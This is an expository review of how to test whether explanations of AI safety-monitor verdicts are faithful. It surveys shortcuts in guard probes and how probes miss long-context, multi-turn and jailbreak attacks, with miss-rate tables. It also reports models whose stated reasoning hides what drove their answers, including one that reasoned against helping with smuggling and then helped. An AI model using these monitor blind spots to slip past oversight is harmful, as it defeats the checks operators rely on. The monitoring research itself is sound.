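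The test also has a loophole. An explanation that repeats the whole message always mentions the inserted word, so it gets a perfect score. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) closed the loophole by measuring correlation: a faithful explainer should mention words that affected the prediction more often than words that didn't. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, simplified this so that it needs only labels. For edit $i$, let $I_i$ be 1 if the edit changed the verdict and $E_i$ be 1 if the new explanation mentions it. The original test and the simplified correlation are then

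$$\text{CT} = \frac{\sum_i E_i I_i}{\sum_i I_i}, \qquad \phi = \text{corr}(E, I).$$

Repeating every message gives a CT of 1 but earns nothing on $\phi$, because the mentions no longer depend on what changed the verdict.

The correlation also depends on how often edits change the verdict, which is a drawback for monitors because few random edits do. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 edits, and the explainer mentions the inserted word in 80% of the cases where it changed the verdict and 20% of the cases where it didn't. If 500 edits changed the verdict, $\phi$ is 0.60. If only 50 did, $\phi$ is 0.31, although the explainer behaves the same way. Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, F-AUROC, which is the area under a curve that plots the first percentage against the second for explanations of different lengths. With only the single point in this example, the area is 0.80 however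 rare verdict changes are.

Siegel and colleagues applied these measures to 75 language models and found that larger and more capable ones scored better on all of them. But in one of their examples, a 72-billion-parameter model's answer depended on an irrelevant word. A text described an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building. The model gave a 99.8% probability to the answer that the text doesn't settle whether the man is outdoors. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the model gave a 93.8% probability to the answer that he is outdoors. Its explanation mentioned only the sweeping, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect that "greyish" had affected the answer.

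However, searching for a word is a crude way to judge an explanation. *The Probabilities Also Matter* acknowledges that the test can count a word as omitted when the explanation uses a synonym, and that an illogical explanation passes if it mentions the right words. For example, an explanation that the monitor flagged the student because "synthesis" is a kind of music would pass.

### Can a reader predict the next verdict?

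A less literal test is to ask what a reader can do with the explanation. If it describes the decision basis correctly, the reader should be able to predict the monitor's verdicts on related messages. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, score it as

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[h_e(x') = f(x')\right]$$

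where $C^*$ is a set of new inputs on which the explanation $e$ implies some answer, $h_e(x')$ is the answer that a reader infers for the new input $x'$, and $f(x')$ is the model's actual answer. They add a measure of generality, which is higher when the new inputs differ more from one another, so that an explanation gets credit for covering many kinds of case.

In one example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, explaining that most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it isn't. The explanation was true, but it would mislead a reader about how GPT-4 answers a related question. Across yes-or-no questions, precision (how often the model's answers matched what its explanations would lead a reader to expect) was about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

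Precision alone can flatter an explanation, because the reader might have predicted the verdicts without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for this with a measure called normalized simulatability gain. A language model predicts the answers twice, first without the explanation and then with it, and

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

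where Acc is the share of correct predictions. A value of 1 means that the explanation made prediction perfect, 0 that it didn't help, and a negative value that it misled the predictor.

The toy monitor can receive seven combinations of features besides the student's, and it flags only one of them, the message with "synthesis" and a chemical's name but no question about quantity. A reader without an explanation might guess that any two features are enough for a flag, and would predict five of the seven decisions correctly. With the explanation that cites the two words, the reader would predict all seven correctly, for an NSG of 1. With the explanation that cites quantity, the reader would predict only three correctly, for an NSG of −1.

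Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, with up to two details changed within a pair. Most were drawn from real records such as patient data. The models explained their own answers, and NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning all five predictor models predicted wrongly after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the sexes were swapped.

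*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also collects one prediction without the explanation and one with it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does this with human readers as well as judge models. None of these studies scored explanations of a live safety monitor's verdicts. A fast classifier should be an easier subject in one respect, since it normally gives the same verdict for the same input. Mayne and colleagues estimate that random variation in one model's answers would have limited even a perfect predictor to an NSG of 78%.

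An explanation can also help with prediction without reporting anything about the decision. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanations with ones written by a model from another family that had given the same answers, NSG was still 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the model's own explanations. Most of the gain therefore required only the question and the answer. An operator should compare an explainer that has a high NSG with a second explainer that is given only the monitor's input and decision. If they score the same, the first explainer is probably only good at guessing how monitors behave.

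### Planting the true basis

All the tests so far have to discover the decision basis by experiment. A planted-cue test avoids this by building the basis in. For a fast monitor, a tester could train a copy on data in which some harmless phrase, such as "kind regards from Leeds", appears only in examples labelled unsafe. The tester then adds the phrase to messages that the copy would otherwise pass, and keeps the messages whose verdict flips. For these, the phrase is known to be what tipped the verdict. The score is a pair of rates:

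$$\text{hit rate} = P(\text{explanation names the cue} \mid \text{cue flips the verdict})$$

$$\text{false mention rate} = P(\text{explanation names the cue} \mid \text{cue present, verdict unchanged})$$

A test needs to measure how often an explainer names an odd phrase both when the phrase flipped the monitor's verdict and when it made no difference. If those rates are 15% and 14%, the explainer is commenting on the phrase because it is odd, and its explanations give almost no information about the monitor.

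With large language models, testers usually plant a cue in the prompt, such as a hint at the answer, and check whether the model's explanation cites it. Mayne and colleagues object that capable models follow such hints less and less often, which leaves fewer cases to score. This is less of a problem for a classifier, because the tester can train it to depend on a cue and confirm the dependence with reruns. A more serious limitation is that a planted phrase is simpler than most things a real monitor learns. An explainer that can spot the phrase might still miss a pattern spread over a whole message.

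Planted bases also make it possible to test the measures themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines the diagnosticity of a measure $F$ as

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

which is the probability that $F$ ranks explanation $u$ above explanation $v$ when $u$ really is more faithful. A measure that ranked pairs by tossing a coin would score 0.5.

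Zaman and Srivastava applied this to free text using their edited models. In one task, a model counts how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The usual answer is two. A copy edited to class the countertop as a fruit and the grape as furniture also answers two, but for different reasons, so the researchers know which explanation belongs to which copy. They tested seven measures, including word insertion and simulatability, on two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. All seven often failed to beat a random baseline.

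This is the strongest reason to distrust any single faithfulness score for a written explanation, though part of the failure may come from how the measures were set up. The word-insertion test used random adjectives and adverbs, which seldom change an answer. It gives only a pass or fail, so two explanations will often get the same result, and the formula Zaman and Srivastava use counts a tie as a failure. They found that measures with a continuous score did better than pass-or-fail ones, which is a reason to log the monitor's probability as well as its label.

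### Scores that leave the monitor out

Several popular measures don't involve running the monitor, and an unfaithful explanation can score well on all of them. One example is the explanation that the toy monitor flagged the student's message as unsafe because the user asked how much of a drug a procedure would yield.

Label recovery is the share of cases in which a reader can work out the verdict from the explanation alone. Here the reader will always succeed, because the explanation contains the word "unsafe". Deleting that word wouldn't help much, since an explainer that has been given the verdict will make a flagged message sound harmful and a passed one sound harmless. Chen and colleagues ask readers about new inputs partly because the verdict leaks into the explanation in this way.

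A judge model can rate whether the explanation is acceptable, and Liu and colleagues used one this way for REALGUARD. Like the explainer, the judge has no evidence from inside the monitor, so it can check whether the reason fits the policy but not whether the monitor used it. A reason such as "the user asked about the amount of a drug" would fit many policies. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how plausible an explanation seemed to people and how precisely it let them predict the model's outputs.

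An overlap score measures how closely the explanation matches a reference, the reasons that a person wrote or marked. If the reviewer who wrote the reference also thought that the quantity was suspicious, the unfaithful explanation scores well. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that overlap and faithfulness scores ranked two methods in opposite orders. Attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model that govern how much each word draws on the others, agreed with human-marked evidence better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280). LIME, which changes the input many times and fits a simple model to the results, gave more faithful evidence (a comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.129). In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared overlap with faithfulness in three language models and found correlations below 0.04. With about 400 items per model, they could have missed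 a weak correlation but not a strong one.

Readers cannot tell what a measure tests from its name alone. One of the faithfulness scores in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) includes a component in which a model writes five questions based on the explanation and then checks whether the explanation answers them. This component measures whether the explanation is complete on its own terms, and the explanation about quantity would pass easily.

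### Objections to deleting text

Deletion tests run the monitor, but on unusual inputs. When everything except the evidence is removed, the student's message becomes "aspirin synthesis", and a classifier trained on whole sentences may have learned nothing about how to score such fragments. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that the result then depends partly on accidents such as the model's random initialisation. Readers of a faithfulness score, however, expect it to reflect what the model learned from its data.

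Hase and colleagues train the model on inputs with random words removed, so that fragments resemble its training data. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. It is a good option for a monitor that an operator has yet to build. After a block, however, retraining would produce a different monitor, so the test would no longer be about the decision under appeal. Basu and Chakraborty make a similar point against methods that adapt a model before testing it. The alternative is to replace words with natural ones. In the chemistry student's caffeine question, for example, replacing "lethal dose" with "median dose" left an ordinary sentence.

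The choice of replacement can change the result. Basu and Chakraborty compared deleting words with filling the gaps with words from other examples. For one model on a task about pairs of sentences, the explanations looked faithful under deletion, where they beat 86% of random alternatives. When the gaps were filled, they beat only 43%, which is worse than random. In 5 of 28 comparisons, only one of the two methods put the explanations above the researchers' threshold for positive evidence. Agreement between the methods is therefore better evidence than a high score from one of them.

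Those percentages depend on a control that older benchmarks lacked. Removing almost anything from a message tends to disturb a neural network, so a high comprehensiveness score may be weak evidence that the particular words removed mattered. Basu and Chakraborty therefore compare the cited words with 50 random selections of the same size and report a win rate, the share of those selections that the cited words beat. In one test of a 70-billion-parameter model's reasoning steps, raw comprehensiveness was 0.95 but the win rate was only 19%. Across 120 such tests, the two measures led to different conclusions about comprehensiveness in 44% of cases, and the raw score was more favourable in nearly all of these. An auditor should be wary of any deletion score reported without this control.

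Overlapping cues cause the opposite error by hiding a real effect. Suppose the toy monitor adds its 2.0 only once, whether a message contains "synthesis", "preparation" or both. If a message contains both words, a chemical's name and a question about quantity, removing either word alone changes nothing, because the other still adds the 2.0. Each word therefore has a comprehensiveness of zero when tested alone. Removing both lowers the probability from 0.786 to 0.332 and flips the verdict.

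Jacovi and Goldberg trace this problem to an assumption behind deletion tests, that each part of the input contributes independently. A practical solution is to remove related cues together as well as one at a time. A cue's effect can also be hard to see when the score is very high. If other features raise the toy score to 6.0, removing "synthesis" lowers it to 4.0, but the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. Comparing raw scores avoids this, because removing the word lowers the raw score by 2.0 in either case.

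When cues overlap, the two standard measures can also rank explanations differently. In the message with both "synthesis" and "preparation", "synthesis" scores better than the chemical's name on sufficiency (0.408 against 0.517, where lower is better) but worse on comprehensiveness (0 against 0.336, where higher is better). *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals can occur between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared error in predicting changes in the model's output from an explanation's importance scores.

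Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the word "faithful" does not fully determine how to measure it, and that whoever picks a measure has to justify it by the explanation's purpose. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to list the principal reasons. By the same reasoning, a user appealing a block needs a removal test, which shows what change would have let the message through. A regulator who wants to know whether the operator's declared grounds were enough to produce the block needs a sufficiency test.

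### Reasons stated as concepts

Explainers seldom cite words. They write that the user "asked how to make a drug", and no single deletion corresponds to that. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, deal with this by having a language model list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. For concept $C_m$, they compute

$$\text{CE}(x, C_m) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'_m|}\sum_{c'} D_{\text{KL}}\left(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\right)$$

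where $\mathbb{C}'_m$ is the set of alternative values for the concept and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's distribution of answers $Y$ moves when value $c$ becomes $c'$. They also compute $\text{EE}(x, C_m)$, the rate at which explanations imply that the concept mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across all the concepts in the question:

$$\mathcal{F}(x) = \text{corr}\left(\text{CE}(x), \text{EE}(x)\right)$$

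On questions designed to bring out social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. These models are now old, and the margins of error are wide because there were only 30 questions. One result is directly relevant to safety systems. When asked whether a rich man or a low-income man was incompetent, the models almost always declined to choose, and the two GPT models attributed this to ambiguity. Without the information about wealth, those two models often chose one of the men, although the question was just as ambiguous. The mention of wealth had triggered the refusal, quite possibly because of safety training, and the models' explanations omitted this.

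Rewriting by concept can still make an unfaithful explanation look faithful. If a tester changes the student's question to "How much aspirin does this packet contain?", the question is no longer about making a drug, and the toy monitor passes it. That seems to confirm the explanation that the user asked how to make a drug. But the monitor also passes "How much aspirin do I get if I make it this way?", which keeps the idea and drops the word. A concept test therefore also needs rewrites that express the same concept in different words. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several at once.

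Another way to separate a concept from its wording is to intervene inside the model. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) identifies concepts that are active both when a model answers directly and when it writes out its reasoning. The researchers subtract those concepts from the model's activations and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. Little or no fall suggests that the stated reasoning was a post-hoc rationalization. For a linear probe the arithmetic is exact. If a concept corresponds to a direction $u$ of length 1 in the activations, removing it changes the probe's raw score by

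$$\Delta z = -(w^{\top}u)(\bar{x}^{\top}u)$$

where $w$ is the probe's weights and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over the message. The hard part is showing that $u$ represents "asking how to make a drug" and not some mixture of that with chemistry homework.

Such tests also partly answer an objection to every method based on changed inputs. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) distinguishes a model's consistency across its outputs from faithfulness to its inner workings. Two monitors could give the same verdict on every possible message but compute it differently, and rewriting messages would never reveal the difference. That difference doesn't matter to a user who wants to know what to change in a message, but it matters to an engineer who is about to retrain the monitor, because two monitors that behave alike may respond differently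 to the same new training data.

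## What do fast monitors actually respond to?

Checking whether an explanation is faithful requires some independent knowledge of what the monitor responds to. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who trained their own probes and text classifiers and then changed the inputs. Companies have published much less about the monitors they run on live traffic, though Google DeepMind's work on Gemini is an exception.

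### How a classifier comes to differ from the policy

A fast monitor usually learns from labeled examples, not directly from the written policy. People or a language model apply the policy to thousands of examples and label each one safe or unsafe. Training then adjusts the classifier's weights until its scores match the labels. The classifier can reduce its error by using any feature that separates the safe examples from the unsafe ones, whether or not the policy mentions that feature.

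Suppose the classifier that blocked the student's caffeine question learned from 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe messages, and the phrase "lethal dose" occurs in 400 of the unsafe ones and 4 of the safe ones. Naive Bayes, one of the simplest text classifiers, would give the phrase a weight of

$$w = \ln\frac{P(\text{phrase} \mid \text{unsafe})}{P(\text{phrase} \mid \text{safe})} = \ln\frac{0.4}{0.004} \approx 4.6$$

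and add it to the log odds that a message is unsafe. If the rest of the message leaves the odds even, the phrase raises them to 100 to 1. The labellers may have marked those 400 messages unsafe because each sender wanted to poison someone, but the classifier receives only the label. The phrase is also much easier to detect than intent, and it points the wrong way in only 4 of the 2,000 examples, so training has little reason to reduce its weight.

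Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. It predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label is supposed to record. Real guard models learn shortcuts too. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one training set, all 10,651 refusals in response to harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful", and that guards trained on such data rely on refusal wording.

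However, a classifier doesn't necessarily use every pattern in the data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested separately whether a pattern was in the data and whether the classifier used it. They had a language model propose surface patterns and kept those statistically associated with a label. A language model then rewrote examples to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label fell, they concluded that the classifier used the pattern.

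In online comments labelled for toxicity, ten patterns passed the statistical filter, and two classifiers built on the small language models BERT and RoBERTa used all ten. Six of the patterns contained words that name demographic groups, so a comment's toxicity score can rise partly because it mentions a group. The rewrites often removed several patterns together, so the measured effect of each pattern is an upper limit. When the researchers removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten still passed on BERT.

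Sentiment classifiers gave the opposite result. They used none of the 13 patterns that could be tested and were strongly associated with positive or negative reviews. On a task about pairs of sentences, BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, after training on the same data. An auditor therefore can't tell from the training data alone what a model bases its decisions on, and has even less chance of telling from the policy.

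### Harmless questions with alarming words

XSTest is a set of test prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program. The probes that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested in *False Sense of Security* wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of these harmless questions.

Wang and colleagues trained the probes on activations from several Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using one collection of harmful prompts and one of ordinary prompts each time. Accuracy was above 98% on unseen prompts from the same collections. But naive Bayes classifiers that only counted words and short phrases mostly scored above 95% too, so high accuracy on this test is possible without any understanding of harm. Most of the probes failed badly on harmful prompts from other collections. The accuracy of one probe trained on Gemma-3-27B's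 activations fell from 99.4% on prompts from its training collections to 0% on HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests.

To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions to change their form, the share that a probe on Llama-3.1-8B correctly passed rose from 21% to 96% on one collection. The probes had learned the typical phrasing of harmful instructions and trigger words. An explainer that had to justify the flag on the bread question would look for something dangerous about bread, even though the probe had reacted to the phrasing.

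These probes were probably easier to fool than a deployed one, because their harmless training examples were general questions and instructions. Developers can add harmless examples that look like attacks, called hard negatives, as Kramár and colleagues did with legitimate cybersecurity questions. Their selected probe still wrongly flagged 6.7% of short hard negatives in testing, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. The 6.7% rate is far better than 40%, but a security student's question is still about ten times as likely as an ordinary one to trigger a false alarm.

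A probe can also learn to recognise where its training examples came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to detect prompt attacks using 18 public datasets. Many of these datasets contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a probe could label their prompts correctly by recognising the dataset's style. When Fomin tested a probe on Llama-3.1-8B using datasets it hadn't trained on, its AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one.

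Fomin then examined individual features, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that converts activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable concept. For feature $j$, Fomin computed

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight in the full probe and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset $i$. A value near 1 means that no single dataset accounts for the feature's weight. Fomin classed features below 0.5 as shortcuts, which covered 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off, and ranges from 14% to 56% under other reasonable choices.

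Deleting the 14 shortcut features from the Llama probe lowered its AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features compensated. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts caused the drop on new datasets. The result also shows that realistic probes can contain overlapping cues, which can make deletion tests misleading. An auditor who saw so little change might wrongly conclude that the probe had never used the deleted features.

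### Which changes of input break a probe

Kramár and colleagues measured how well probes that detect cyber misuse work on inputs unlike their training data. They trained the probes mostly on short prompts, because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much. They tested them on long prompts, conversations that become malicious over several turns, and known jailbreaks. The long prompts surrounded a request with whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

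| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe, highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 7.6% | 82.1% |
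| Selected probe, highest-scoring window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails on long attacks because it averages a score over every token, so surrounding text dilutes a harmful request. Suppose the 50 tokens of a request score +10 each and 899,950 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each. The request alone averages +10, but the whole prompt averages about −0.999, so the probe passes it. An explainer might wrongly write that the code made the request look like legitimate development work, when the request's tokens still score +10 each and the volume of other text lowered the average.

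Taking the highest scores instead of the average causes the opposite error. Among 900,000 harmless tokens, a few are likely to score high by chance, and the MultiMax version in the table flagged 82.1% of harmless long prompts. The faithful explanation of such a flag is that a few tokens scored too high. An explainer that looks for a harmful theme in the whole prompt will miss this cause.

The selected probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. This nearly solved the problem of length, but the probe still missed multi-turn attacks about three times as often as short ones. Chance also affects what a probe learns. Kramár and colleagues trained each design on the same data from 100 random starting points and found that performance could vary substantially between them.

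### Where in a conversation the harm occurs

A label for a whole conversation doesn't show which part was harmful. Alfano and colleagues therefore trained their cyber-misuse probe on a separate label for each passage, meaning one request, action or explanation. To measure the effect, they trained pairs of otherwise identical probes, one on passage labels and one on a single label per conversation.

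They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, counting only performance at false-alarm rates up to 10%. In one pair, the probe with conversation labels was slightly better at picking out harmful conversations (0.958 against 0.947). But it was much worse at locating harmful requests within them (0.641 against 0.900) and harmful assistance from the model (0.614 against 0.863). The other two pairs showed the same pattern.

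Two monitors can therefore agree about which conversations are harmful while responding to different parts of them. An explainer that points to the most harmful sentence may be right about the probe trained on passage labels and wrong about the other. Most comparable probes are trained on coarser labels. According to Alfano and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI use a label for each turn, and Google DeepMind uses one for each conversation.

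Even with passage labels, the first alarm often comes before or after the first harmful passage. The test set for the full probe contained 2,828 harmful conversations. At its more sensitive setting, the probe first raised an alarm before the first harmful passage in 279 of them, during it in 1,586, and after it in 795. It never flagged the other 168. An explainer that always named the first harmful passage as the trigger would be wrong in at least 1,074 of the 2,660 flagged conversations, or about 40%.

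The probe also flagged 21.0% of passages labelled harmless in harmful conversations, compared with 0.80% in conversations that were harmless throughout. This probe keeps a running memory of the conversation, so earlier text may raise its score on later passages. Some of the labels may also be wrong. When the researchers read the flagged passages, many appeared to contain harmful content that the labelling model had missed. Both effects probably contribute to the 21.0%, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

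### A boundary that the policy doesn't describe

A classifier can differ from the policy without relying on a shortcut. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of reasoning models that label a message by reasoning about it and a written policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) observes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still classify content better than these models, but gives no figures.

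One likely reason is that labels contain information missing from the policy. A policy might prohibit "actionable instructions", and reviewers might settle over thousands of cases how much detail counts as actionable. A classifier trained on their labels can learn that convention, which a model given only the policy would have to guess.

An explainer that reasons from the policy may therefore describe a different boundary from the one the classifier learned. Suppose the classifier matches careful human labels on 95% of messages and the explainer matches them on 90%. The two would then disagree on between 5% and 15% of messages. On those messages, the explainer's reading of the policy leads to a different verdict, so it can hardly describe how the classifier reached its own.

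Reasoning models have improved a lot since October 2025, but newer results on long conversations are similar. Alfano and colleagues gave their cyber policy to Kimi K3, a general language model, and had it score each passage in a single call. With each monitor set to flag about 5% of harmless conversations, Kimi K3 detected 72.7% of harmful passages and the probe detected 93.1%. The comparison favours the probe because its training labels and the test labels came from the same labelling process. On isolated cybersecurity requests from another source, the language models did better than the probe when false alarms had to be rare. Even if a language model applied the policy more accurately than the probe, its explanations would describe its own boundary between harmful and harmless text, not the probe's.

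The mismatch is probably largest in borderline cases. The labelling process left a passage unlabelled if different answers to its policy questions led to different outcomes, and training ignored the probe's scores on those passages. The live probe still has to score similar passages, so it extrapolates from clearer cases. An explainer can always give a policy argument for the resulting verdict, but the probe had no labels for borderline passages to learn from.

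The explainer may also get the policy wrong. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented content, such as language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to apply.

### What a reader of the text can't see

An explainer that knew the policy perfectly could still lack information that a probe used. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, compared how well people, language models and a linear probe predicted whether a reasoning model was about to give an unsafe answer. The model received a harmful request and wrote out its reasoning. The people and language models read that text, while the probe used the corresponding activations.

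The reasoning was often misleading. In one example, the model's reasoning about a drug-smuggling request included statements that smuggling is illegal and that it shouldn't provide methods, but the model then provided them. With 100 training examples and 60 test examples, the probe had a higher F1 score for detecting safe answers than GPT-4.1, the reasoning model o4-mini and seven graduate students. Students who had studied the training examples did worse than those who hadn't, and in interviews they described relying on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

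Larger tests on one 7-billion-parameter model gave the following F1 scores.

| Test set | Linear probe on activations | Best monitor reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 69.1 | 52.1 |
| SORRY-Bench | 71.1 | 52.0 |
| HarmBench | 73.7 | 65.0 |

The probe's advantage did not hold on every measure, since for two other models the best text monitor equalled or beat it on a score that summarises performance across all thresholds. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between activations and answers may be only a correlation. They predicted a model's own answers, not a monitor's verdicts, so their study doesn't measure how well anyone can explain a probe. The study does show that a simple probe of activations can extract useful information that capable readers of the same text miss.

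A model's activations depend on its weights as well as the text, and a reader of the text doesn't have those weights. The same message therefore produces different activations in different models, and can get different verdicts. In an extreme case from Fomin's results, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks in a dataset called InjecAgent, while a probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. Both probes had been trained on the same datasets, which didn't include InjecAgent. An explainer that received one of those attacks and the policy would have the same evidence for both probes. If it also received the verdicts, it could see that the probes differed, but not why.

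### Where unfaithful explanations are most likely

Unfaithful explanations should be most common when the verdict rested on a shortcut, such as the form of a sentence, the style of a dataset or the length of a prompt. An explainer that reasons from the policy will look for grounds in the policy, which gives it no reason to mention these features. It has a fair chance of naming what the monitor responded to if the policy names it too, as with a request for weapon-making instructions.

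This is an inference from the evidence on shortcuts and the information that explainers receive, not a measured result. A planted-cue test could check it by comparing how often the explainer names a planted phrase that the policy prohibits with how often it names an irrelevant planted phrase. The difference might be small for obvious trigger words, because a language model that sees a block on "How to kill a Python process" may well guess that "kill" caused it. It is much less likely to identify a cue that is spread across 900,000 tokens or visible only in the activations.

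Some explanation methods remove shortcuts on purpose. In a linear probe, feature $j$ contributes $z_j w_j$ to the raw score, where $z_j$ is how strongly the feature is active. Fomin proposes ranking features by $z_j w_j r_j$, where the factor $r_j$ lowers the rank of features that depend on a particular dataset. This changed the 20 top-ranked features in 98.1% of 1,000 samples. The new ranking may help an analyst who wants to know what is suspicious about a prompt, but for an auditor it is less faithful than the original, because the features it ranks lower did contribute to the score.

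This pattern matters most to auditors, because shortcuts are a likely source of wrongful blocks and unequal treatment. An average faithfulness score could easily hide the problem. Suppose 90% of a monitor's blocks rest on grounds that the policy names, and the explainer identifies those grounds 80% of the time. The other 10% rest on shortcuts, which the explainer identifies only 5% of the time. Its average score would still be 72.5%.

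## How well does a reasoning model explain a verdict it did not make?

The 80% and 5% in that example are invented, and no published study appears to have measured such rates for a safety monitor on live traffic. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which a language model explained another classifier or a label from an earlier call to the same model.

In the plainest set-up, the explainer receives a message and a fixed verdict, and the prompt asks why the verdict came out that way. *FaithLM* (2024) sets this out formally, in terms close to these:

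$$y = f(x), \qquad e \sim g(\,\cdot \mid x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the message, $f$ is the monitor, $y$ is its verdict, $g$ is the explainer and $e$ is the explanation. The monitor affects the explanation only through its verdict, so for a given message and verdict, the explainer writes the same kind of explanation however the monitor works.

### Why this invites rationalization

A language model continues the text it is given, so when a prompt asks why a message is unsafe, the natural continuation is a list of dangers. The model can nearly always produce one. For *EVADE* (2025), researchers had language models explain the possible labels for pairs of sentences. The models tended to explain every label, or almost every one, and the researchers thought this unlikely to match how much people really disagree.

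The explainer also can't check its answer against the monitor. Imagine that ten operators run ten different small classifiers, and that all ten block the student's caffeine question. Six classifiers react to "lethal dose", three to the phrase "how to work out" and one to the mention of rats. Each operator gives the same explainer the same message and the same verdict, so the explainer has identical evidence in all ten cases. The best it can do is name "lethal dose" every time, which is faithful for six operators out of ten. In general,

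$$P(\text{faithful}) \le \max_b P(b \mid x, y)$$

where $P(b \mid x, y)$ is the probability that a monitor which gives verdict $y$ to message $x$ does so on basis $b$. A more capable explainer can get closer to this ceiling by knowing more about what classifiers tend to react to. To get above it, the explainer needs evidence about the particular monitor.

Most explainers probably fall well short of the ceiling, because they aren't prompted to guess what classifiers react to. In this example they would again cite intent to cause harm, which is wrong for all ten operators.

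Choosing an explainer by how convincing it sounds makes the problem worse, and a bigger model may not help. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measures whether readers, simulated by language models, can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading its justifications. On mathematical and factual questions, neither larger models nor post-training (the tuning after initial training) consistently made this easier. Neither did rewording the justifications or calibrating expressions of confidence better.

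### Language models as explainers of other classifiers

An early experiment gave the explainer a much better chance. Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Explainers*, had GPT-4 explain classifiers that predicted things such as income or loan default from tables of data. They made 16 slightly changed versions of each input, ran the classifier on them, and put the changes and results in the prompt. GPT-4 then ranked the features by importance. The prompts called the features A, B, C and so on, so GPT-4 couldn't rely on general knowledge about what affects income. Its rankings were about as faithful as those of standard explanation methods, some of which had access to the classifier's internals.

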